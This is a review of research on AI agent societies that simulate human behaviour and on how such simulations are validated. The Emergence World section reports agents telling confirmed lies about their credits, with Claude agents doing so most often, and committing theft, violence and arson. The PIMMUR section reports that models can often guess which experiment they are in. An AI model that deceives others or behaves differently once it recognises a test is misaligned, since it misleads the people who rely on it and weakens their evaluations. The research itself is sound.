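Dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency makes sense because no agent can be expected to predict answers that people give more or less at random. But an agent can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time repeats their answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time and score 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

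Guessing the most common answer to each question also gives a high ratio, which became clearer in the November 2026 version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. That version replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and leaves out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last column of the table below gives the share of the gap closed between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

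| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent given demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

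Always guessing the most common answer scores 0.75 without any knowledge of the individual. The interviews still help a lot, closing half the remaining gap. Agents given only details such as a person's age, race and politics barely improved on the guess, which is a concern for most artificial societies because their personas contain little more.

Park and colleagues also looked at where the gain came from. An interview contained direct answers to about one question in ten and evidence from which the model could infer answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might be enough.

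The agents did worse at predicting choices in economic games. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between each agent's choice and its counterpart's. The average error was 0.28 for agents given interviews, 0.27 for agents given demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. When the participants played a second round, their choices differed from their first by 0.21. The two-hour interviews therefore improved predictions of what people say about themselves, but not of how they divide money. Agents in a simulated market or village have to make choices of the second kind all the time.

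Several of the researchers have since founded or taken stakes in companies that build such simulations, though they collected the data before then. The new version is more critical of the method than the old one.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An experimenter may need only the simulated group, not each individual, to react to a message or policy as real people would. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They prompted GPT-4 to respond as various Americans would to each version of the material, and used the difference between the average responses as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as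 human forecasters' predictions.

*Nature* published the study in 2026, with slightly different totals. Correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public at GPT-4's training cutoff, so data leakage is an unlikely explanation. However, the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation does not measure. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is five times too large.

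A simulation that overestimates effects can lead researchers to plan a study with too few participants. In the 2026 version of the interview study, agents given demographics overstated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2, and agents given interviews and survey answers overstated them by 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If an effect takes about 400 people per group to detect, a 4.9-fold overestimate would make it appear to need about 17.

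Newer models have helped predict which effects are large and which are small. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07, GPT-4's at 0.89, and those of 119 human experts at 0.87. Interaction effects, where one factor changes the influence of another, are harder. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant and replicated 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interaction effects, according to *The AI interviewer*, a review of such work. A society consists largely of such interactions. For example, people may believe a rumour only when it comes from a friend.

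### Too little variety

Agents built on the same model share its vocabulary and knowledge, and they tend to resemble each other more than people do. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested this with a task in which people name words that begin with a given letter. Across 34 models and 45 configurations, many gave a plausible average number of words, but none reproduced the full range of human performance. Combining several models did not reproduce that range either.

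In the interview study, the answers of agents given demographic information had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of the participants' answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised it to 0.87. This narrower spread also explains some of the exaggerated effects, because psychologists usually measure an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 30% too small, the effect looks 43% larger. That increase is much smaller than the 8.2-fold exaggeration, so the agents must also react too strongly to the treatments, unless their answers vary much less in experiments than in surveys.

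Using a newer model did not solve the problem. GPT-4o had reduced the variety among demographic agents very little, while Claude Opus 5.5, released much later, reduced it a good deal. Training on behavioural data helped more with survey answers. Park and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, on participants' interviews and their own answers. The trained model came closer to the real spread of survey answers than Claude did with the same information in its prompt. In the economic games, however, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Its average error fell to 0.24, lower than that of any agent working from a prompt, so judging by average error alone would favour the version with almost no variety.

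### The average person and the caricature

An agent can differ from others and still fail to resemble the person it represents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) listed five distortions in agents modelled on real individuals, including a drift towards a generic respondent. Park and colleagues reproduced this drift. Their agents with demographics gave the same answer as an agent with no description 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person they represented only 61% of the time. Agents with interviews and survey answers matched the agent with no description 64% of the time and the person they represented 73% of the time.

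Group labels in a prompt can push simulated individuals towards stereotypes. Among the participants in the interview study, the average correlation between a political attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26. Among agents given demographics it was 0.57, so conservative agents hold conservative views on far more subjects than real conservatives do. Using interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.38. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that when a model speaks as a member of a demographic group, its answers are often closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say than to what its members say. The US polling organisation Pew Research Center has concluded from its own tests and others' that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

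Caricature can seriously distort studies of polarisation. If every simulated conservative holds the full set of conservative opinions, the two camps are far apart before anyone posts anything.

Evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that newer models and combinations of models did not improve accuracy. They work with the polling firm Verasight, which has an interest in the answer. One system they tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This pattern would be expected if models partly repeat the polls in their training text.

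Training on surveys gives a similar split between familiar and new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a small model trained on survey data with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. The small model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 82.9% for Opus 5 and 80.9% for Opus 5.5. The paper measured error by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the simulated percentages to match the real ones. On new questions, the small model's error was 4.7%, against 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. These errors are small, but they are for national percentages, which are the easiest thing to get right.

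### A warning from a guessing game

*Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) used a game in which two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each request therefore shows how many steps ahead the player has reasoned.

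Most people who play ask for 17 or 18, but the language models mostly asked for 19 or 20. Nearly every approach the researchers tried failed to reproduce the human distribution, and the failures varied unpredictably with the language of the prompt and the role the model played.

In this game the models did not reason as far as people do. In the interview study's games the agents had the opposite fault, since their choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money. No single correction would fix both. Of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, this bias towards earnings was the only one that interviews and survey answers did not reduce. Further training reversed it, making the agents contribute too much.

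### Half a billion households

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds personas for 500 million synthetic households from survey data and adjusts them to match some known population totals. Each persona has 36 fields, such as income, debts, education and attitudes to risk. A small model with 421 million parameters, trained on 2.93 million survey-based examples, generates the households' decisions, and ordinary code does the accounting.

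The small model picked the recorded answer 74.6% of the time on survey questions about money that it had not seen answered. Guessing the most common answer to each question scored 71.8%. On a smaller sample of the same test, the small model scored 74.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, but the two were only about one point apart on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Training on behavioural data therefore helped, but knowing about the particular household added little. On one set of questions, the model scored 74.4% with the correct profile and 71.2% with no profile.

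The researchers then offered 12 million of these households a purchase of 20,000 yuan with a matching loan, and separately one of 30,000 yuan. Each household could postpone the purchase, or borrow for half or all of it. All 2,364,307 households headed by someone 65 or older postponed both times. Real older people vary, and Li and colleagues say that this result needs checking against real demand before anyone uses it in a forecast. In a smaller test with the same households and model, raising the purchase and the loan by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

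A third experiment compared simulated spending with that of 1,060 real households around a tax cut in 2018. The model with the lowest average error per household had an error 3.4% below that of a standard economic calculation, but it underestimated average spending by 19.7%. This can happen because a few households spend far more than the rest. Suppose three households spend 50, 60 and 190. Predicting 60 for each gives an average error of 47, while predicting 100, the true average, gives an average error of 60. The forecast with the smaller error therefore underestimates average spending by 40.

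### From individuals to a group

Errors can also grow or shrink when agents are combined. If every agent is wrong in its own way, the errors largely cancel in a total. Agents that run on one model tend to be wrong in the same way. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the average error of N agents is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

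If 1,000 agents have independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of their average error is a thousandth of σ². With ρ = 0.1 it is about a tenth of σ², roughly what ten agents with independent errors would give.

Interaction makes a shared error larger still. Imagine a platform where each user's chance of sharing a post is 10%, plus b times the share of other users who have shared it. If x is the share who end up sharing it, then x = 0.1 + bx, which gives

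x = 0.1 / (1 − b)

Suppose the chance that someone shares a post is 10% plus b times the fraction of users who have already shared it, where b is 0.8 for people and 0.85 for agents. If a researcher tests them one at a time and tells each that 20% of users have shared the post, 26% of people and 27% of agents will share it, a difference few surveys could detect. But if they influence one another until sharing levels off, 50% of people and 67% of agents will share it. Agents could well be too easily influenced in this way, since Feng and colleagues found that all five of their models followed others more readily than the volunteers they were impersonating.

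Lost variety can have the opposite effect. In Macy and Evtushenko's crowds of 100, the thresholds for joining a riot averaged 25, with a standard deviation of 12.2. Such a crowd has about a 13% chance of containing nobody willing to start. If the spread shrinks by 13%, as it did even for the best-informed Claude agents, that chance rises to about 39%, although each person's threshold changes by only about 1.3 on average. An agent society with both faults would start fewer riots than a real crowd but join them more eagerly, and we cannot tell from tests of single agents which fault would have the larger effect.

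## Which collective patterns appear, and do they match human ones?

Researchers have to run a whole simulated society to learn how its agents behave as a group. In these simulations, rumours spread, opinions harden, agents pass laws, and in some towns they burn down buildings. How much this tells us about people depends on what the researchers could compare it with. Some had records of what real people did in the same situation, others had a theory or a well-known regularity, and some had nothing outside the simulation.

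### Simulations checked against records

Social media sites keep unusually good records of who passed a message on and when. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used such records to replay 198 real posts from Twitter (now X). Each case involved 100 to 700 users, and the researchers knew the path the post had taken among them. They gave every agent a real user's profile, list of followed accounts, recent posts and usual active hours. At each three-minute step, a recommendation system chose which posts an active agent would see, and the small model Llama 3 8B decided what the agent did with them.

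Yang and colleagues compared the simulated and real spread on three measures. Scale is the number of users who took part, depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users who are the same number of reposts away from the author. Ten users who all repost directly from the author give a depth of 1 and a maximum breadth of 10, while ten who repost one after another give a depth of 10 and a maximum breadth of 1.

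The simulated curves missed the real ones by around 30%, measured by a root-mean-square error scaled to make posts comparable. Averaged over all 198 posts, scale and breadth showed no clear bias, though Yang and colleagues point out that overestimates for some posts can cancel underestimates for others. Depth was clearly too low. They attribute this to their simplified recommendation system, which handles famous accounts better than the ordinary users who pass a post along. The simulator is therefore weakest at reproducing word of mouth.

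Some of the agreement also came from the researchers' input data. When they made every agent active at all hours instead of using the real users' habits, the match got worse.

A second test was based on a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on the herd effect. Yang and colleagues had 3,600 generated users vote on 116,932 real Reddit comments, covering seven topics, over 40 steps. Some comments started with one like, some with one dislike and the rest with neither. Agents and people gave similar final scores to comments that started with a like. After an early dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while agents added more dislikes or withheld likes. The agents therefore herded more than people mainly after dislikes, and a simulation built on them would overstate how much one early dislike lowers a comment's score.

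The effect of an early dislike also depended on population size. In a further test with false statements, it made no difference among 100 agents, but among 10,000 agents, comments under disliked posts disagreed with the false statement more strongly than comments under other posts. A modeller who tests on a small population to save money could miss such an effect.

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 10,000 agents at once, giving them needs, emotions, jobs and a city to move around in. Their closest comparison with real records is for Hurricane Dorian, which hit the south-eastern United States in 2019. They simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, using profiles drawn from census data, and sent them weather updates. The share of agents in each district who travelled on a given day fell from 70–90% before the storm to about 30% during it, then recovered.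 Over nine days, the number of simulated trips fell and rose at about the same times as in commercial records of real movement, with some differences at the storm's peak.

Matching nine daily values with a single dip is a modest test. Piao and colleagues also normalised the trip counts, which removes any difference in the overall amount of travel. The agents received weather updates about the coming hurricane, so a rule-defined model with the single rule "stay at home in a hurricane" would produce a similar dip.

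For basic income, Piao and colleagues simulated a population like that of Texas cities where a real trial had taken place. They ran the economy once without payments and once with $1,000 a month for every agent from step 96, and compared the next 24 steps. Agents with the payments spent more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire, as participants in the real trial had. The comparison with the trial covered only the direction of these effects, not their size. Most people would guess without a simulation that giving people money raises their spending, and a government would want to know how much of each $1,000 people spent.

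Two other experiments had less to match. In one, agents discussed gun control, and Piao and colleagues counted how many moved towards the extremes.

| Messages the agents received | More polarised | More moderate | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion only | 39% | 33% | not given |
| Persuasion from their own side | 52% | not given | not given |
| Persuasion from the other side | none | 89% | 11% |

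The last row adds up to 100%, so every agent that heard from the other side moved towards its view to some degree. Piao and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing views could curb polarisation, but they had no human comparison group, and agents this easy to persuade would make almost any campaign look effective. The single agents that Feng and colleagues tested were also too easily influenced.

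In the other experiment, hundreds of agents shared news of a real case that caused public outrage, in which a woman was found chained up in Xuzhou, China. Inflammatory versions of the news spread further than neutral ones and made the agents more emotional, which agrees with earlier research on how such messages spread. As a remedy, suspending accounts that kept sharing inflammatory posts worked better than cutting the links through which those posts spread. A real platform would care most about this comparison, but it is the only result the researchers had no record to check against.

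### Known patterns and classical theory

When no records exist, researchers can compare a simulated society with what theory predicts. Theories of how opinions spread are a natural choice. Around 2000, Deffuant and colleagues, and separately Hegselmann and Krause, proposed "bounded confidence" models, in which an opinion is a number and people influence each other only if they already roughly agree. In the Deffuant version, when persons i and j meet, i's opinion changes to

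xᵢ + μ (xⱼ − xᵢ)   if |xⱼ − xᵢ| < ε

and j's changes in the same way. Here μ sets how far they move and ε is the widest gap across which they will listen. With μ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, people at 0.2 and 0.4 both move to 0.3, while people at 0.2 and 0.8 ignore each other. A population with a small ε splits into separate camps. One with a large ε comes to agree, and since each meeting leaves the pair's average unchanged, it agrees on the average of its starting opinions.

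Chuang and colleagues tried language-model agents in place of these numbers in 2023. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, they found a strong bias towards accurate information, which led the agents to consensus whatever personas they were playing. Such a consensus differs from the one in the older models. Suppose that in every round the group's average opinion M moves a small fraction b of the way towards the answer m that the model favours:

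M(t+1) = (1 − b) M(t) + b m

If b is 0.05, the distance to m shrinks by about 90% in 45 rounds, wherever the group started. In the Deffuant model, b is zero and the average never moves. Real groups can talk themselves into agreeing on something false, but a simulated group of this kind probably won't. That is a serious drawback, because researchers often build such models to learn why some people keep rejecting what most experts believe.

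The agents' built-in bias towards accurate answers can also produce a good match for the wrong reason. In a later study, Chuang and colleagues looked for the "wisdom of partisan crowds", in which people who see the average belief of their own political side move closer to the truth. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, list the study among the successful reproductions of human behaviour. But agents with this bias would move towards the truth even if the group had no influence on them.

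*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* tries to prevent the drift with written rules. It models Irish opinion in the two weeks after an anti-immigration march in Dublin in April 2025. The population has 100 agents, of whom 45% are centrists, 25% favour immigration, 20% are far-right and 10% work in the media. The language model writes each agent's daily post and scores it from −1 (strongly for immigration) to +1 (strongly against). Ordinary code then updates the agent's attitude, with a resistance to change of

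inertia = 1 − 0.5 × openness

where openness runs from 0.1 to 1. The least open agent has an inertia of 0.95 and the most open one 0.5. Disagreement can last in such a society, but the formula then deserves part of the credit for it.

Some studies look for a well-known pattern instead of testing a theory. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), James He, Steve Rathje and colleagues looked for homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves, in an online society of 33,299 chatbots. Communities formed around a shared language and, among the 17,746 chatbots that mostly used English, around similar content.

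Yang and colleagues looked for group polarisation, in which like-minded people become more extreme after talking to each other. They gave 196 agents cautious views and had them discuss whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel or keep writing ordinary ones. Every ten steps they asked each agent for its advice, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it was more cautious than at the start. Over 80 steps the advice grew more cautious, and the shift was larger when the agents ran on a version of their model that had lost its safety training. The direction matches the textbook pattern, but the agents were reading a stream of cautious posts, and a program that simply repeats the tone of what it reads would drift the same way.

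Researchers can also compare a language-model society with an older simulation. Tang and Törnberg made a similar comparison between a rule their model had written and Schelling's rule, and found similar clusters. Larooij and Törnberg argue that agreement with an older model is evidence about people only if somebody has checked the older model against people. Language-model households could therefore reproduce Schelling's clusters without resembling any real town.

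### Why a match is weak evidence about individuals

Some patterns appear whatever the individuals are like. One of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review checked its agents against the "friendship paradox", that most people have fewer friends than their friends do on average. A version of this is plain arithmetic. If you list everyone's friends and average how many friends those friends have, the result is

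mean number of friends + variance / mean

Suppose one person in a group of five is friends with the other four, who don't know each other. The mean number of friends is 1.6 and the variance is 1.44, so the average friend has 1.6 + 1.44/1.6 = 2.5 friends. The average friend has more links than the average member in any network whose members differ in how many links they have, including networks of airports, so finding this pattern among chatbots is no evidence that they make friends as people do.

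Other patterns do depend on individuals, but, as with segregation, different individual behaviour can produce the same pattern. In the hurricane simulation, about 30% of agents travelled each day during the storm. This could happen if everyone had a 30% chance of going out each day, or if the same 30% of people, perhaps those with jobs they can't miss, went out every day while the rest stayed at home. Over three days, however, 66% of the first population would go out at least once (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% of the second. Two simulations could therefore match the records equally well but give an emergency planner very different estimates of how many people face danger.

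A match is therefore stronger evidence if it would be unlikely when the agents are nothing like people. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents decide as people do. Seeing a pattern that would appear 95% of the time if they do and 80% of the time if they don't should raise that estimate only to 23%. If the probabilities were 60% and 5%, the estimate should rise to 75%. Finding that agents spend more when they have more money is evidence of the first kind. Matching the depth of human repost chains would be closer to the second, but the agents in OASIS did poorly on this.

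A mismatch can also be ambiguous. The chains may have been shallow because agents are less inclined than people to repost what a friend has reposted, or because the recommendation system rarely showed them such posts.

### Societies with nothing to match

Some simulations have no human counterpart to compare with. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes societies of agents living in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality shared a village for 20 minutes. Their goal was to survive and make the village efficient. They sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards, engineers and other roles, and mostly kept them. When the developers removed the part of the program that lets agents infer each other's intentions, the roles became alike and no longer lasted. When they changed the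 village's goal, a military society produced scouts and an artistic one produced curators. Another language model, GPT-4o, inferred the roles from the goals the agents had set themselves.

Altera also tested whether agents obey laws. In each run, 25 agents lived under a constitution that taxed 20% of what they carried, and three others campaigned for or against the tax. The agents paid about 20%. Halfway through they voted on amendments, and in one run the average payment fell to 9% after they cut the rate to between 5% and 10%. In a control condition, the developers collected the agents' opinions but left the constitution unchanged, and payments did not change. The experiment is well designed, with four runs per condition, and separates the effect of the written law from that of the campaigning, but nobody measured a human village with the same tax for comparison.

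The largest society was a single run with 500 agents, including 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke religion whose god is a flying spaghetti monster. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but the measure made this almost inevitable. An agent counted as a convert permanently once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", even if it was mocking the priests.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents, built five towns that differed only in the language model behind the inhabitants. Each town ran for 15 days and had ten agents with the same set of roles, more than 40 places and over 120 possible actions. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. They could propose laws, which needed 70% of the vote to pass. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the program let agents commit all three.

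| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The Grok town died out in about four days. Hardly any agents in the GPT-5-mini town broke the law, but all the agents there died within a week because they neglected to earn energy. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent gives 237 crimes for the mixed town instead of 352, which would still place its total between those of the Grok and Gemini towns.

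The Claude town was peaceful, and its agents voted for 98% of the proposals put to them, but they also told more confirmed lies than agents in any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, the town's currency, and said it had none, although the accounts showed that it had some.

### What people would do, and what AI agents do

Emergence World provides very little evidence about what ten people would do in such a town. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, so any forecast of human behaviour based on the runs would depend on which company's model the researchers used. The four single-model towns can't all resemble a human one, and the study has no human town to show which comes closest.

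The runs are much better evidence about how groups of AI agents behave than about human groups. Companies are starting to deploy agents that work for weeks alongside agents from other developers, and Akkil and colleagues designed their platform to study how such groups behave. For that purpose, the agents don't need to represent people.

Agents in Project Sid vote on taxes because their language model was trained on a lot of text about voting and taxes. Altera's developers accept that their agents therefore cannot show how a democracy or a currency could arise from nothing. This makes the simulation a poor account of early human societies, but it is not a problem for studying AI agents, because agents in actual use will have been trained on similar text.

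A result's value also depends on the question. Agents that pile on after an early dislike are an inaccurate model of Reddit users, but the finding matters to a website that hosts thousands of automated accounts, because those accounts might pile on in the same way and skew its rankings.

In its announcement, Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models in a mixed town, and concludes that safety is a property of the whole group. The evidence for this is thin. In Akkil and colleagues' own table, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. There is stronger evidence that living with other models made Grok agents commit fewer crimes. In the Grok town, 4.6% of the agents' actions were crimes. At that rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would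 have committed about 105 crimes in their 2,277 actions, but they committed ten.

Even so, the mixed town was one reported run, and its agents varied widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 crimes, and the third committed three. The researchers ran each configuration several times and say each town's character stayed the same, though the numbers changed. They chose the vendors' cheaper models to save money, and they make no causal claims about them. An agent may also treat arson in a toy town as a move in a game, in which case the arson would be a poor guide to how the same model would manage a company's accounts.

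### How published studies check themselves

Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers validate published simulations of human society. On 27 March 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic work, and found 209 papers. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and checked the reference lists of the papers they kept. They included studies that used a language model to generate the behaviour of several interacting agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. This excluded work on single agents, such as Park and colleagues' interview study, and papers that only presented software. Thirty-five studies qualified.

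Of the 35 studies, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 used nothing else. In some, researchers asked people whether the agents seemed believable, as in Smallville. In others, the researchers themselves argued that a result resembled a familiar social pattern. About half of the 35 made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models.

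Some studies asked a language model to judge the output of other language models. Emergence World gives an idea of how wrong such a judge can be, because Akkil and colleagues could check its judgments against the town's accounts and logs. Their judge, a Gemini model, flagged 44 deceptions in the mixed and Gemini towns, but only 17 held up. Several false alarms involved agents who had truthfully reported someone else's theft or arson. Most published simulations have no accounts to check, so errors like these would go unnoticed.

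Larooij and Törnberg asked whether each study tested the mechanism or outcome its simulation was meant to explain, whether it used evidence from people, and whether its result held across repeated runs. Studies often failed the first criterion. If a simulation studies how a feed algorithm changes what people share, showing that the simulated posts read like human ones doesn't help much. It would be better to check whether agents share, respond to repeated exposure and form ties as real users do. Even studies that used human data rarely met this standard.

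By the same standard, the repost chains in OASIS are a good check for a study of how news spreads, but not for one of why people believe it. The hurricane comparison suits a study of daily travel, but it doesn't show whether the same agents would respond realistically to a tax.

One person classified all 35 studies, and the search predates Emergence World and much other recent work, so the counts describe the field's first few years. They are probably roughly right about the most common fault, which was reporting a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to cost. At June 2025 prices, a society of 100 agents making 100,000 calls cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000, or $100,000 with the larger GPT-4.1. (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million for GPT-4.1,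 but this is a slip, since they put one run at $100.) But thirty repeats of one combination on the cheapest model would have cost only $150, so prices don't explain the single runs.

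## Do the patterns emerge, or come from the prompt, the training data and the setup?

Anyone can read Schelling's rule and confirm that the segregated blocks in his model are emergent. This is harder to check with language-model agents. Their prompt may already specify the behavior, or the model may have learned the experiment's expected result in training. The result may also depend on a choice that the researcher thought unimportant, such as whether to describe a person in a paragraph or a list. Any of these can produce a pattern that looks emergent and even matches human records.

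### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits simulations in which language-model agents act out social behaviour. The auditors searched four databases and found 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026, that contained 576 such studies. They graded each study on six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The principles came from flaws the auditors saw in a pilot review of 39 papers.

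| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another, for example in background or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
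| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

The first three principles are fairly easy to meet. A study meets the profile principle, for example, if its agents have at least one of six kinds of description, such as a job. The last three are harder, and most studies failed each one. Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six principles, while 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The rest reported too little to tell.

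The 2.4% is lower than the separate rates because it counts only studies that pass all six tests. If the tests were independent, the six rates would multiply to about 4%. A study that fails one test can still support a narrower claim. The auditors accept, for instance, that a researcher may tell agents to be selfish if the question is how selfish people behave.

For the unawareness test, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was about. On average, the models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases. They recognised 84% of the studies based on games of strategy, 95% of those where players bargain over a sum of money, and only 25% of the open-ended agent societies.

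An agent that correctly guesses an experiment's purpose when asked may not consider it when choosing a move, or may not act on it. The six models were also newer than those in many of the studies, so the original agents may have recognised less. In the pilot review, older models guessed correctly 50.8% of the time, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. But the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of studies, so the rise could come from the studies, the models or both. Running old and new models on the same studies would separate the two effects.

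For minimal control, the six models looked for instructions that steer agents towards the result. They flagged 50.6% of the prompts on average, but Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 flagged 72%. The auditors compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.49, which means that humans and models agree on about three prompts in four if each flags half of them.

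The models tended to count personality descriptions as steering, which the human judges did not, so 50.6% may be too high. But the two models that agreed best with the humans (0.61 each) flagged 45% and 52%, so about half seems a fair estimate, though 33 simulations is a small sample.

### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reran five published simulations, first in their original form and then with the suspect features changed. They chose studies that had released their code, broke the principle of minimal control or the principle of unawareness, and claimed to resemble human behaviour, so the five can't show how often results would fail across all 576 studies. The reruns mostly used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The auditors conclude that reported patterns "often vanish or reverse", which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

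**Fake news.** In a 2024 simulation by Yuhan Liu and colleagues, two of 30 agents start out believing a false story, and all of them talk to one another for 20 rounds. The prompt told agents that people are prone to confirmation bias and that the agents should be too. With this instruction, 56% of agents believed the story at the end. Without it, 33% did. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap shrank to 16 points. Agents with the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while agents without it often reasoned that they should verify the story first. The instruction thus accounts for about two-fifths of the believers, but the story still spread without it, from two agents to about ten.

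The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that relationships settle into balanced arrangements. For example, two people who share an enemy become friends. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested this with three agents who repeatedly decided whether they felt positive or negative about each other. Each agent has a view of the other two, so there are six views and 64 (2⁶) possible starting arrangements. Across ten runs from each starting arrangement, 61% of the runs ended in balance.

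In that version, the program showed every agent how the others felt about each other, and agents often cited Heider's theory when deciding. The auditors then gave the agents personalities, made them work out the others' relationships from conversation, and let them describe their feelings in their own words. Balance fell to 34%. An agent whose two friends were enemies would typically remark on the awkwardness and stay friends with both. Making agents talk had almost no effect by itself. Adding personalities lowered balance by 14 points, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26, as much as the whole redesign.

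Some balance remained here too. If balance requires both members of a pair to feel the same way, only five of the 64 possible arrangements (8%) are balanced, so 34% is still more than four times the rate expected by chance. The excess may only mean that the agents were friendly, since three mutual friends count as balanced. Part of the drop may also come from a change in measurement, because the new version used a sentiment program to sort the agents' descriptions into positive and negative. If that program misread 5% of them, about a quarter of the trios would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶).

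**The telephone game.** Another 2025 study passed messages along a chain of 15 agents and told each to relay the text "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted from the original faster. The auditors found no statistically significant difference between these chains and ones where agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. The difference was close to significant (P = 0.079), though, so the result doesn't show the two are the same.

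**Following the crowd.** Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether it switched. In the auditors' version, the agent had to learn its peers' opinions by talking to them. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original, which would raise a 20% chance to 28%. The new version isn't obviously better, because the two designs answer different questions. The original resembles social media, where users see counts of likes, while the auditors' version resembles a meeting, where people hear each other's arguments.

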